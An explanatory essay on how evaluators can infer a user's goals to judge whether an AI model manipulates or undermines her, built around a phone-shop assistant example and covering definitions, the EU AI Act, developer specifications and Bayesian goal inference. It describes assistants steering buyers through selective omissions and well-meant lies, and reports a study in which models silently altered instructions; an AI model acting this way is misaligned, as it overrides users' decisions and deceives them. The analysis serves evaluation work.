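# How to infer a user's goals well enough to tell when an AI model undermines them

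## Why a charge of manipulation can depend on the user's goals

In writing about artificial intelligence, manipulation means influence on a person's beliefs or choices that is objectionable in a way ordinary persuasion is not. The concern applies to recommender systems, which pick what a person sees next on a video or shopping site, and to language models, which power chatbots and assistants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways manipulation can arise without any designer intending it. A model may imitate manipulative passages in its training text, or its developers may train it to increase approval, clicks or watch time, which it can sometimes do by manipulating people instead of helping them.

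The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments by an international group of experts, notes that researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Many definitions depend on how the influence works, such as whether it is hidden or bypasses the person's reasoning. Others depend on its effect on the person. Under a *goal-frustration definition*, influence is manipulative if it works against the goals of the person it acts on. This fits a complaint people make ("it got me to buy something I didn't want"). But applying the definition requires knowing what the person wanted, which is difficult because people describe their goals badly, act on them inconsistently and change them.

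### Two phones

Suppose a user is saving for the deposit on a flat when her phone breaks, and she asks a shop's AI assistant which new one to buy. The shop sells two phones, one for £200 with an ordinary camera and one for £700 with a much better camera. The shop is the assistant's operator (the company that deploys it) and earns more on the £700 phone. The assistant recommends the £700 phone, and she buys it.

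Suppose an evaluator has two guesses about what she was after: the lowest cost, or the best camera. The deposit makes the first more likely without ruling out the second, since she may photograph weddings at weekends. The evaluator can write each guess as a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve a goal. Under lowest cost, the cheap phone scores 1 and the dear phone 0. Under best camera the scores swap. The evaluator also needs a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the model's influence. Say that she would have bought the cheap phone. Then, for either goal,

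effect of the assistant = score of what she bought − score of what she would have bought.

If her goal was the lowest cost, that gives 0 − 1 = −1, and if it was the best camera, 1 − 0 = +1. *Undermining* means leaving a user worse off, by the user's own goals, than the baseline would have. So the assistant undermined her if she wanted to save money and helped her if she wanted good photographs, even if the transcript was identical in both cases. The baseline matters just as much. If she would have bought the expensive phone anyway, the effect is zero on both goals, however questionable the assistant's pitch was.

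Most buyers care about both cost and the camera. If cost has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the camera has the rest, the cheap phone scores *w* and the expensive phone scores 1 − *w*. The effect of steering her from the cheap phone to the expensive one is then 1 − 2*w*, so the assistant undermined her goals if *w* is above one half. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating *w*.

A *goal* is an outcome a person is trying to achieve, such as owning a working phone for as little money as possible. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as the cheap phone over the expensive one. A *value* is something a person cares about over the long run that makes particular goals worth having. For this user, it might be a home of her own. Evaluators learn about preferences from different kinds of evidence, which often conflict. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants ("something cheap,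 please"). Her *revealed preference* is what her choices suggest she wants, such as a good camera if she has spent the week clicking on camera reviews. Her reflective preference, or *reflective aim*, is what she would stand by after informed and unhurried thought. Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect, but Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, report an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are too weak a target for AI systems, because a preference can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to what the person thinks she can get.

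### Which parts of a definition need her goals

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found four elements from which people build them: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An *incentive* exists, roughly, when changing a person's behaviour would raise the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can check for one without knowing anything about the user, by drawing a causal influence diagram with arrows running from the system's actions to the quantity that its developers train it to maximise. If a path runs through the user's behaviour, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. For the shopping assistant, the path would go from recommendation to purchase to the shop's earnings. The shop's higher margin does not by itself establish that path. The evaluator would have to find sales or earnings somewhere in the training, and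 would have to look at all of it, since a model that has only copied sales talk from the internet will have neither in its objective.

*Intent* separates a system that reliably acts on an incentive from one that does so by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they state that this is not a claim about an inner life. The causal definitions they review require the system's own utility function and model of the world, which cannot be inspected directly in a language model. A more practical test is to change the payoffs of actions and see whether behaviour adapts. For example, one could check whether the recommendation changes when the shop moves its higher margin to the cheap phone, though this is again evidence about the model.

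*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her, so it depends on what she knows. Asking her is not fully reliable, because people misunderstand how these systems operate and tend to say yes to a leading question. Her wishes matter in one respect, because Carroll and colleagues treat influence that a person knows about and meaningfully assents to as persuasion.

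*Harm* is hard to judge without considering her goals. Carroll and colleagues consider a counterfactual account on which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. Applying this account requires deciding what "without it" means. Comparing her with her own earlier state makes every significant change look harmful, including becoming better informed. Comparing her with how she would have changed anyway (the "natural shift") is better, but the absence of a recommender could mean a random list, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. For the phone, the alternative could be the shop's web page sorted by price or a knowledgeable friend, and the two might lead her to buy different phones.

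Someone then has to decide what "better off" means. The standard could be her own goals or an outsider's account of her interests, and Gabriel and colleagues describe harm as a setback to legitimate interests. But an evaluator who relies on an outsider's account still has to weigh one goal against another. Anyone who says that £500 towards a deposit matters more than years of better photographs has chosen the weight *w* on her behalf. Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be politically fraught in any realistic setting.

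### Definitions that look at the method

Manipulation can also be defined by its method, without reference to the user's goals. The best-known attempt is the hidden-influence account of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 described manipulation as intentional and covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Policy writers like the account's simplicity, but Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, collects counterexamples. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know why. A website makes its subscription tedious to cancel, and its customers know this but stay subscribed. Guilt trips, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers as the classic case, work on people who recognize them. Conversely, many hidden influences on everyday decisions are harmless.

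On other accounts, influence is manipulative when it *bypasses reasoning*. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion, by contrast, works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. This has become a common working definition: Google DeepMind's experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) use it, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has a similar one. Klenk objects that bypassing reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. People accept testimony from a credible source without much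 deliberation, and nobody calls that manipulation, while charm and peer pressure can manipulate someone whose reasoning is running normally.

On Robert Noggle's *trickery* account, a manipulator intends to make someone believe, want or feel something she should not. This fits a scammer who poses as a relative in a text message, but it is harder to apply to software. Klenk gives the example of a website that automatically tests two designs on its visitors and keeps whichever sells more. The winning design may be full of tricks that nobody intended. Klenk would instead look for indifference, meaning influence chosen because it works and not because it shows people reasons. A shopping assistant tuned for sales would fit that description well.

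*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these ideas in its definition of manipulation. A language model's communication is manipulative if the human's response benefits the model and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure. The model doesn't need to intend this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it might count a story that plays on the emotions as manipulative.

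Most definitions of manipulation that mention the user's goals also include a condition about the method used. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer "rather than the user's reflective interests". *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in long conversations, has a category for a model that claims to share the user's goals while steering away from what the user originally intended. Christian Tarsney's definition comes closer to relying on goals alone, since it compares a person's choice with the one she would endorse under better conditions.

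### The same three cases

The two approaches lead to different conclusions when the influence is true but harmful, or false but kind. Three variations on the phone purchase illustrate this.

In the *selective pitch*, the assistant describes the expensive phone's camera accurately, quotes the monthly instalment, and never mentions that a £200 phone exists. The user buys the expensive phone, but would otherwise have bought the £200 one.

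In the *kindly trick*, the user is about to buy the expensive phone. To protect her savings, the assistant falsely tells her that it is out of stock, and she buys the cheap one.

In the *unwelcome warning*, she is again about to buy the expensive phone. The assistant correctly points out that the extra £500 is what she saves towards the flat in a month. She is annoyed, but she buys the cheap one.

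| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed reasoning | Trickery | Goal frustration, if she wants lowest cost | Goal frustration, if she wants best camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pitch | Yes, if she misses the omission | Probably | Yes, if the aim is a mistaken belief | Yes | No |
| Kindly trick | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unwelcome warning | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The kindly trick and the unwelcome warning have identical entries under goal frustration because the phone she ends up with is the same in both cases, and so is the phone she would otherwise have bought. A definition based only on her goals could not distinguish a lie from honest advice. It would count both as manipulation if she wanted the camera and neither if she wanted to save. I think this is the most serious objection to the pure form, and it explains why most writers keep a method condition.

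Well-meant tricks raise a further difficulty. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls his mother telling his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when they had found a fatal brain tumour. Sunstein does not know whether she was wrong, but he thinks a manipulative act might be good, and that one should define manipulation before judging it. A definition based purely on goal frustration conflicts with this approach, because influence that serves the person's goals never counts as manipulation. Milder examples raise the same problem. Some German motorways have painted lines that get closer together before a dangerous stretch, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and slow down. Gabriel and colleagues call this purportedly benign. The lines presumably serve the drivers' goal of arriving alive, but they work through an illusion rather than by giving drivers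 a reason to slow down.

The selective pitch is a problem for the other side, because a pitch can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, prefers to define manipulation as intentional influence by means that compromise good judgement. One such means is to draw attention away from some considerations and fix it on others. Sunstein gives the example of a landlord who gets tenants to look only at the monthly price and not at the high costs of electricity, water and repairs. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can alter someone's choice environment.

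Every recommendation leaves things out, so whether an omission is cherry-picking depends on what the user wants. Leaving out the £200 phone hides the most important fact from a user who wants to save money, but a wedding photographer would have rejected that phone anyway. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, rational persuasion supplies *relevant* facts, and a fact's relevance depends on somebody's purposes. An evaluator who adopts a method-based definition therefore still needs some idea of the user's goals, at least to judge omissions, though not to judge the out-of-stock lie.

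The warning is the easiest case to judge if the assistant states it plainly. It would be harder to judge if the assistant added a picture of the user at sixty in a rented room. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic images of the dangers of smoking do not clearly seem manipulative, although they may give people no new information.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which is done by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting her biases, whatever the result, from *outcome harm*, which is done by the result itself. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, someone persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

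The kindly trick causes process harm, but no outcome harm if the user is a saver. The warning causes no process harm, and whether it causes outcome harm depends on what she wanted. Undermining is the kind of outcome harm that an evaluator measures by the user's own goals.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harms because, they argue, people agree more widely about them, they are easier to act on, and damaged reasoning tends to produce bad outcomes anyway. They say outcomes vary too much from person to person. For example, encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. This difficulty is real, and it is a reason to learn about the user, because a finding of process harm alone doesn't show whether she lost anything. *Responsible Personalisation* adds that detecting influence is not enough and that researchers must judge it against the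 user's goals as well as the designer's.

### The test in the EU AI Act

European law combines a test of process with a test of outcome. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person also takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others. Impaired decision-making concerns the process and significant harm concerns the outcome, while showing that she would have decided otherwise requires a baseline for comparison.

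The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, describes manipulative techniques as a way to persuade people into "unwanted behaviours". Harm to financial interests counts, as does harm that accumulates over time. The provider need not intend the harm, and a technique can fall under the ban even if people are aware of it, provided they cannot resist it. Lawful advertising is not, in itself, harmful manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even where nobody intends to manipulate.

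The selective pitch might easily meet the baseline condition, since she would otherwise have bought the cheap phone. One overspend of £500 looks too small to be significant harm, though steering all her shopping for several years might be different. If she wanted the camera, it is hard to find any harm or anything unwanted. The Act has no clause on finding out a user's goals, but an authority could hardly decide a case like this without considering them. There is little enforcement practice to draw on. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, calls for case-by-case assessment, and about a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since reopened Article 5 to deal with AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate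 images made without consent.

### What the evaluator has to do

For an evaluator who wants to know whether the assistant undermined this user, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Decide which of her wants count: the words of her request, the purpose behind it, or what she would stand by on reflection.
2. Write the candidate goals down as reward functions, and use her past choices to judge how probable each one is.
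3. Ask her, in a way that does not suggest the answer.
4. Where her words and her choices conflict, look for the reason before trusting either.
5. Fix the baseline before seeing any results, then test the model and compare what happens with what would have happened.
6. Score both outcomes under every candidate goal. If the assistant comes out badly under all of them, it does not matter which guess was right. With the two phones it does matter, and the evaluator needs more evidence about her.
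7. Go back later to see whether she regrets the purchase, and check that the assistant did not change the goal itself, because a goal it has changed is a poor standard for judging it.
8. Record separately how the influence worked, and decide whether all this supports a finding of undermining, a charge of manipulation, or neither.

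## Choosing which of the user's goals the model is held to

An evaluator has to decide which of the user's wants matter before estimating what she wanted. People have both immediate and deeper wants, and a recommendation can serve one while setting back another. Suppose the user writes to the shop's assistant, "My phone's broken, which one should I get? I'd like a good camera." The assistant recommends the £700 phone, and she buys it. Without the assistant, she would have bought the £200 one.

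### Five readings of one message

Her literal request was for a good camera, and she got the better of the two. But people usually ask for one thing because they want another. Her *intended goal*, what she is trying to achieve by turning to the assistant, might be a working phone that takes clear pictures of the flats she views, so that she can compare them at home. The cheap phone would do that too. She may also have constraints she didn't think to mention, such as not spending the money in her deposit account. That constraint comes from her long-term plan to buy a flat, which she has because she values having a home of her own.

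| Reading | What she wants | Effect of the £700 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal words | A good camera | Served her |
| Intended goal | A working phone that takes clear pictures of flats | None, since either phone would do |
| Unstated constraint | To leave the deposit account alone | Undermined her, if the money came from there |
| Long-term plan | The full deposit as soon as possible | Undermined her by about a month's saving |
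| Value | A home of her own | Very little, unless purchases like this keep happening |

The verdict changes from good to neutral to bad, then most of the way back to good, although the transcript and the phone stay the same.

Each time we ask why she wants something, the answer seems to get closer to what she cares about, but there is less evidence for it. Her words are in the transcript, and a follow-up question would often reveal her purpose, but her values are mostly guesswork. Her values also rule out very little. Wanting a home of her own is compatible with owning a nice phone, and if she also cares about becoming a good photographer, that value would favour the purchase. A sensible place to stop is the highest level for which she has given some evidence herself.

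The user's lower-level goals still matter after the evaluator has considered higher ones. An assistant that considered only the deposit might tell her to get the old phone repaired. That suggestion is useful, but she would be right to be annoyed if the assistant offered nothing else.

### Four standards

She can also be mistaken about what she wants at any of these levels. She may not know that the cheap phone exists, or she may be in a mood to spend. So the evaluator has to decide whether to go by what she said or by what she would say under better conditions.

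The simplest standard is the *instruction as given*. Anyone with the transcript can apply it without guessing what the user was thinking. It works badly when the wording is loose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public rules for its models, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up his desktop and loses all his files. The standard also doesn't catch the selective pitch, in which the assistant never mentions the cheap phone, because the user asked for a good camera and got one.

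An *informed preference* is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts. If she would choose the £200 phone after seeing it, its price and some photographs taken with it, the pitch undermined her. But an informed choice can still come from a passing mood. If she knows all about both phones and wants the expensive one this afternoon because a colleague has just bought it, then by this standard the assistant served her, even if she regrets it by Sunday.

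The standard of *reflective endorsement* holds the assistant to the aim she would endorse if she also had time to think. Her wish to match her colleague is a *momentary impulse*, a want that drives her choice now but that she wouldn't stand by later, so the assistant undermined her by this standard.

She could still reason badly, however long she had. Suppose the shop offers the £700 phone at £35 a month for two years, which comes to £840. She has the figures in front of her all week but still thinks of the phone as costing £35. If she endorses the purchase on those terms, it meets the reflective standard. Only a *fully informed and rational* version of her would correct the mistake, and nobody can ask that version what she wants.

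Each of these standards corrects more mistakes than the one before, but also replaces more of what the user said with a guess about what she would say.

### Second-order desires and the idealised adviser

The reflective standard draws heavily on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which distinguishes between wanting something and wanting to want it. The user's desire for the new phone is a *first-order desire*. If she wishes she cared less about gadgets, that is a *second-order desire*, a desire about her own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in to the craving, he does something he wanted to do, but he acts on the desire he wanted to resist. (Economists'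 two-selves models instead give each side of such a conflict its own preferences.) If the user feels the same way about gadgets, an assistant that plays on her love of them is encouraging the desire she wants to resist.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. A user might wish she cared less about gadgets only because her friends laugh at her. If she needs a third desire to approve the second, the series has no obvious end. Frankfurt later answered that it ends when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly, with no remaining conflict about where she stands. An evaluator therefore has reason to ask the user which of her desires she would like to act on, but also reason not to treat her first answer as final.

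Peter Railton went further in "Moral Realism" (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. For Railton, Lonnie's real interest is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want.

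It matters that Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie rather than acting in Lonnie's place. A user who already knew everything about phones would have no reason to read a review, so copying her would be a mistake. But she might well advise the actual user to read one before buying.

### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, takes over the idea of an adviser and lowers the ideal until a researcher could come close to arranging it. He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice C if it "tends to move its addressee's behavior in choice C further away" from how she would endorse behaving under *semi-ideal conditions*. A statement can be a piece of text of any length. She is in semi-ideal conditions when she

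1. has had all the available information relevant to the choice put in front of her, and
2. has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity in general, for instance on the public internet. To "endorse" an action is to judge, from those better conditions, that it is rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances. The statement moves her "further away", and is therefore manipulative, if it tends to make her choose an option that she would regard, from the semi-ideal position, as worse than the one she would have chosen without the speaker's intervention.

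These conditions are much weaker than Railton's. The user has only public information and limited time, and she may deliberate badly or draw the wrong conclusions from that information. Tarsney chose weak conditions deliberately. He argues that nobody can know what a person would do under fully ideal conditions, so a definition that relied on them would invite paternalism.

To apply the definition to the selective pitch, the evaluator would show the user both phones' prices, reviews and sample photographs, along with the total cost of any payment plan, and give her an evening to consider them. The evaluator would then ask which phone someone in her position, with a broken phone and a deposit to save, should buy. If she says the cheap one, the pitch moved her to a phone she regards as worse, and it was manipulative if it tends to have that effect. If she says the expensive one, the pitch was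 not manipulative, even if it was misleading. She would not see the shop's profit margin on each phone unless the shop has published it.

Tarsney's definitions handle the kindly lie that the expensive phone is out of stock better than a pure goal-frustration definition does. If the user would endorse buying the cheap phone, the lie isn't manipulative by his definition. But under his parallel definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs about some question away from those she would endorse under the same conditions. The lie is deceptive because a glance at the shop's stock page would correct her belief.

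Honest advice can still be manipulative. Suppose the assistant gives a keen photographer the unwelcome warning about her savings. She gives in and buys the cheap phone, though she would have ranked it below the other one if she had read all the reviews and had an evening to think. If the warning tends to have that effect on her, it is manipulative, even though it was true and relevant.

Tarsney's way of comparing options can also miss cases where the assistant keeps the user from her best choice. Suppose she was about to spend £900 at a different shop, and the assistant persuades her to buy the £700 phone instead while hiding the £200 one, which she would have liked best. The pitch passes because she regards the £700 phone as better than what she would otherwise have bought. An evaluator who cares about the hidden phone needs a second baseline, such as what she would have bought after seeing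 a straightforward list of the shop's phones.

Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to defining deception by its effects alone. He argues that definitions like Tarsney's don't capture what people ordinarily mean by strategic deception, include simple, less dangerous cases along with the serious ones, and give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. Berger would require the system to have something that works like a belief that the claim is false, and something that works like a desire for the other party to believe it. He doesn't discuss manipulation, but the same objection applies. An assistant that steers buyers towards the wrong phone because its price list is out of date could count as manipulative. Tarsney accepts this because his practical concern is what AI systems do to people, and a system that talks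 customers into harmful purchases is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Tarsney's approach seems right for the evaluator's narrower question of whether the assistant undermined the user. The out-of-date price list matters when deciding what to call the assistant's conduct and how to fix it.

The definition also takes a lot of work to apply. A direct test would compare people's choices without the model, their choices after using it, and the choices they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can arrange. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and he would have other AI systems do much of the checking.

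### Whether reflection has a definite answer

David Sobel argued in 1994 that accounts like Railton's may have no answer to give. Put in terms of the user, the argument runs:

1. What she really wants is what she would want if she fully knew what each option would be like for her.
2. For some options, a description isn't enough, and she would have to know that life from the inside.
3. She can't take in all those lives from one standpoint. If she tries them one after another, the earlier ones colour the later ones, and some lives depend on never having known the alternatives. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover all the memories at the end, and there may be no single way she would react to that.
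4. Different ways of informing her could therefore produce different preferences, and nothing marks one of them as the correct one.

So there may be no answer to what she would want with full information. This problem is small when she is choosing between two phones, since an afternoon with each would tell her most of what there is to know, but it is much larger when she is choosing between ten years as a serious photographer and ten years in her own flat. This is another reason for an evaluator to judge a phone recommendation by something close to the user's intended goal rather than by the best life she could lead.

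In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. The user would need a different memory and imagination, and perhaps a different temperament, to absorb all that information. The resulting person might find flats and cameras equally dull, and it isn't clear why her opinion should count for the woman with the broken phone. Railton can answer that the adviser is thinking about the actual user's situation and not her own, but the adviser's concerns still come from a personality that the user doesn't share.

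In a paper the following year, Rosati proposed that idealised conditions matter only if the person, thinking clearly in the ordinary way, would care about what she would want under them. An evaluator can apply this fairly easily by asking the user, before showing her anything, what she would want to know about the phones, and how long she would want to think, before trusting her own decision.

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a method they call *preference purification*. Many behavioural economists start from a person's inconsistent choices, remove the effects of supposed mistakes, and treat what remains as the person's true preferences. This assumes that everyone has a consistent set of preferences that psychological errors distort. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find no psychological theory that supports the assumption. They consider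 a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect knowledge, memory and self-control, he could still feel more drawn to whichever is at the front, without making any error of logic. So removing his errors need not leave a single preference between cake and fruit.

This also affects semi-ideal conditions, because the evaluator has to present the information in some order. If the user endorses the expensive phone when its reviews come first and the cheap phone when its price comes first, the evaluator has found no settled preference for the assistant to undermine. The evaluator can check for this by varying the order. If the user gives the same answer each time, the evaluator can use it without any theory about an inner rational agent. Otherwise, the reflective standard gives no answer for her.

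Sugden would judge markets by the opportunities they give people to get what they might want, not by how well the results match people's supposedly true preferences. On that view, the selective pitch is objectionable because it hid an option from her, whichever phone she would have chosen.

### The paternalism objection

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic statement of the political worry about this in 1958. Someone who claims to know what another person's "real" self wants can ignore what she actually says and tell himself that he is respecting her freedom.

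The argument also applies to AI systems. Nobody can observe the idealised user, so someone has to predict what she would want, and the prediction depends partly on which reasons the predictor finds convincing. Someone who thinks expensive phones are silly will expect her to agree once she has thought about it. If the assistant then acts on that prediction against her present wishes, the predictor's values have replaced hers. Tarsney makes a similar argument against allowing AI systems to mislead people for their own good. He argues that such systems would in effect promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators, and that paternalism is mostly unnecessary where those beliefs and values are uncontroversial.

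Current models sometimes replace an instruction with their own judgement. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model changed or weakened the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, against 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, and in about three quarters of the cases they admitted substituting their own judgement.

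The study measures departures from the instruction, so it doesn't show how many of the changes users would have welcomed. A manager might be glad that a model softened a harsh HR policy, but she can't accept or reject a change she doesn't know about. AlShikh's standard allowed models to suggest changes as long as they kept them separate from the draft, which would have given users the advice and left the decision to them.

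The best reply to the objection is that a standard for judging a model doesn't give the model permission to act on it. An evaluator can ask whether the user would endorse the £700 phone on reflection without allowing the assistant to cancel her order. This reply is weaker if developers train on the evaluator's scores, because a model that learns to match the evaluator's guess about what she would endorse on reflection will end up acting on that guess. The judgement should therefore come from actual users whenever possible, and the evaluator should mark down any change the assistant made without telling the user, even a beneficial one.

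### What developers say their models should serve

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models. Its account of helpfulness covers nearly all the readings of the phone request. Claude should interpret a user's request neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to the goals behind it and the standards she hasn't stated. It should also respect her right to make the decisions that are hers to make, and care about her long-term wellbeing. Anthropic warns against technology that serves short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and says that people should rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. An operator such as the phone shop can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against the user's basic interests.

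The constitution doesn't rank these considerations for a case like the phone. Respect for her autonomy suggests recommending the good camera she asked for, while concern for her wellbeing suggests mentioning the deposit. A critic in Lawfare complains that the document lists at least fourteen competing values "in no particular order", including autonomy and individual wellbeing, and leaves Claude to weigh them. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

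OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The first of the new edition's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new part covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. If the user had told the assistant about the deposit last month, that would now be relevant to her question about phones.

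OpenAI also addresses the paternalism objection, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). It says that a model fails people in cases they didn't foresee if it follows only the literal instruction or aims at immediate approval, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to raise those points when appropriate. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In the phone example, the model should mention the £200 phone and the deposit, then sell the customer whichever phone she chooses.

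Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they give little help with hard cases. He also reports that the order of authority is essentially unchanged. In the 2025 edition, a developer's instructions outranked a user's when the two conflicted, and OpenAI noted that their goals might differ. In the phone example, the developer is acting for the shop. An assistant may therefore follow the rules about whom to obey and still not serve the user, so an evaluator has to test for that separately.

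### Writing the standard down

Five readings of the message and four standards for each give the evaluator twenty possible tests of the same recommendation. Anyone who chooses among them after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. The evaluator should therefore write down the standard before testing, in enough detail that another evaluator could apply it and get the same answer. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its rules: people then have something concrete to examine and question.

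The statement should name the level of goal, how much information and time the user gets, whose answer counts, and what the evaluator will do if the user has no stable answer. It should also set the user's goal before the conversation as the baseline, in case the assistant changed it. A reasonable default is the intended goal, within any constraints she has stated or would confirm if asked, judged by what she endorses under conditions close to Tarsney's. An evaluator can also report results under other standards, but should say in advance which one decides the verdict.

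For the phone, the statement might read:

> The assistant is held to the goal the user intended before the conversation, which was to get a working phone that takes clear pictures of flats, and to her wish to leave the deposit account alone. To test which phone meets her goals, she sees both with their prices, sample photographs and the full cost of any payment plan, takes a day to think, and then says which one she endorses. Half of the users tested see the cheap phone first. If the order changes which phone most of them endorse, the result is "no settled preference". The baseline is the phone she would have bought from the shop's ordinary web page. The assistant may question her instructions openly, but departing from them without telling her counts against it, even if she is pleased with the phone.

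## Inferring goals from what users do

Even with a written standard for which goal counts, the evaluator still has to find out what that goal was for a particular user. Part of the evidence is what she has done, such as the phones she bought before, the pages she opened and the drafts she corrected. The usual method for inferring a goal from such a record is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

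In its Bayesian form the method has four steps.

1. List the candidate goals, each written as a reward function.
2. Choose a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's goals produce her choices, mistakes included.
3. Work out how probable the observed choices would be under each goal.
4. Multiply each result by how probable that goal seemed beforehand (the *prior*), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*.

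### One earlier purchase

The evaluator shouldn't start with the disputed purchase, because the assistant may have caused it. If that purchase counted as evidence that the user wanted a good camera, every successful sales pitch would create evidence that it was harmless. Suppose she bought her previous phone from the shop's ordinary web page, without an assistant. She had the same kind of choice then, between a cheap phone and an expensive one with a better camera, and she bought the expensive one.

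The candidate goals are again lowest cost and best camera, and the evaluator starts with an even prior. The behavioural model is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how reliably she picks what serves her goal. The phone that fits the goal has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, so

P(dear phone | best camera) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

P(dear phone | lowest cost) = 1 / (e^β + 1).

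If β is 2, these are about 0.88 and 0.12. With an even prior, the posterior for best camera is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. If β is 0.5, the same purchase gives a posterior of only 0.62.

One such choice multiplies the odds on best camera by e^β, which is about 7.4 when β is 2 and 1.6 when β is 0.5. This makes it easy to try another prior. For example, the evaluator, who knows about the flat deposit, might start by giving best camera only a one-in-five chance.

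| β | Assumption about her | Posterior for best camera, even prior | Posterior for best camera, prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She picks at random | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | She often picks the wrong phone for her goal | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 2 | She usually picks the right one | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Infinite | She never errs | 1 | 1 |

Each further purchase multiplies the odds again, as long as her goal stayed the same and she made each choice separately. After seeing her buy two expensive phones and one cheap one, the evaluator has the same odds as after seeing her buy one expensive phone.

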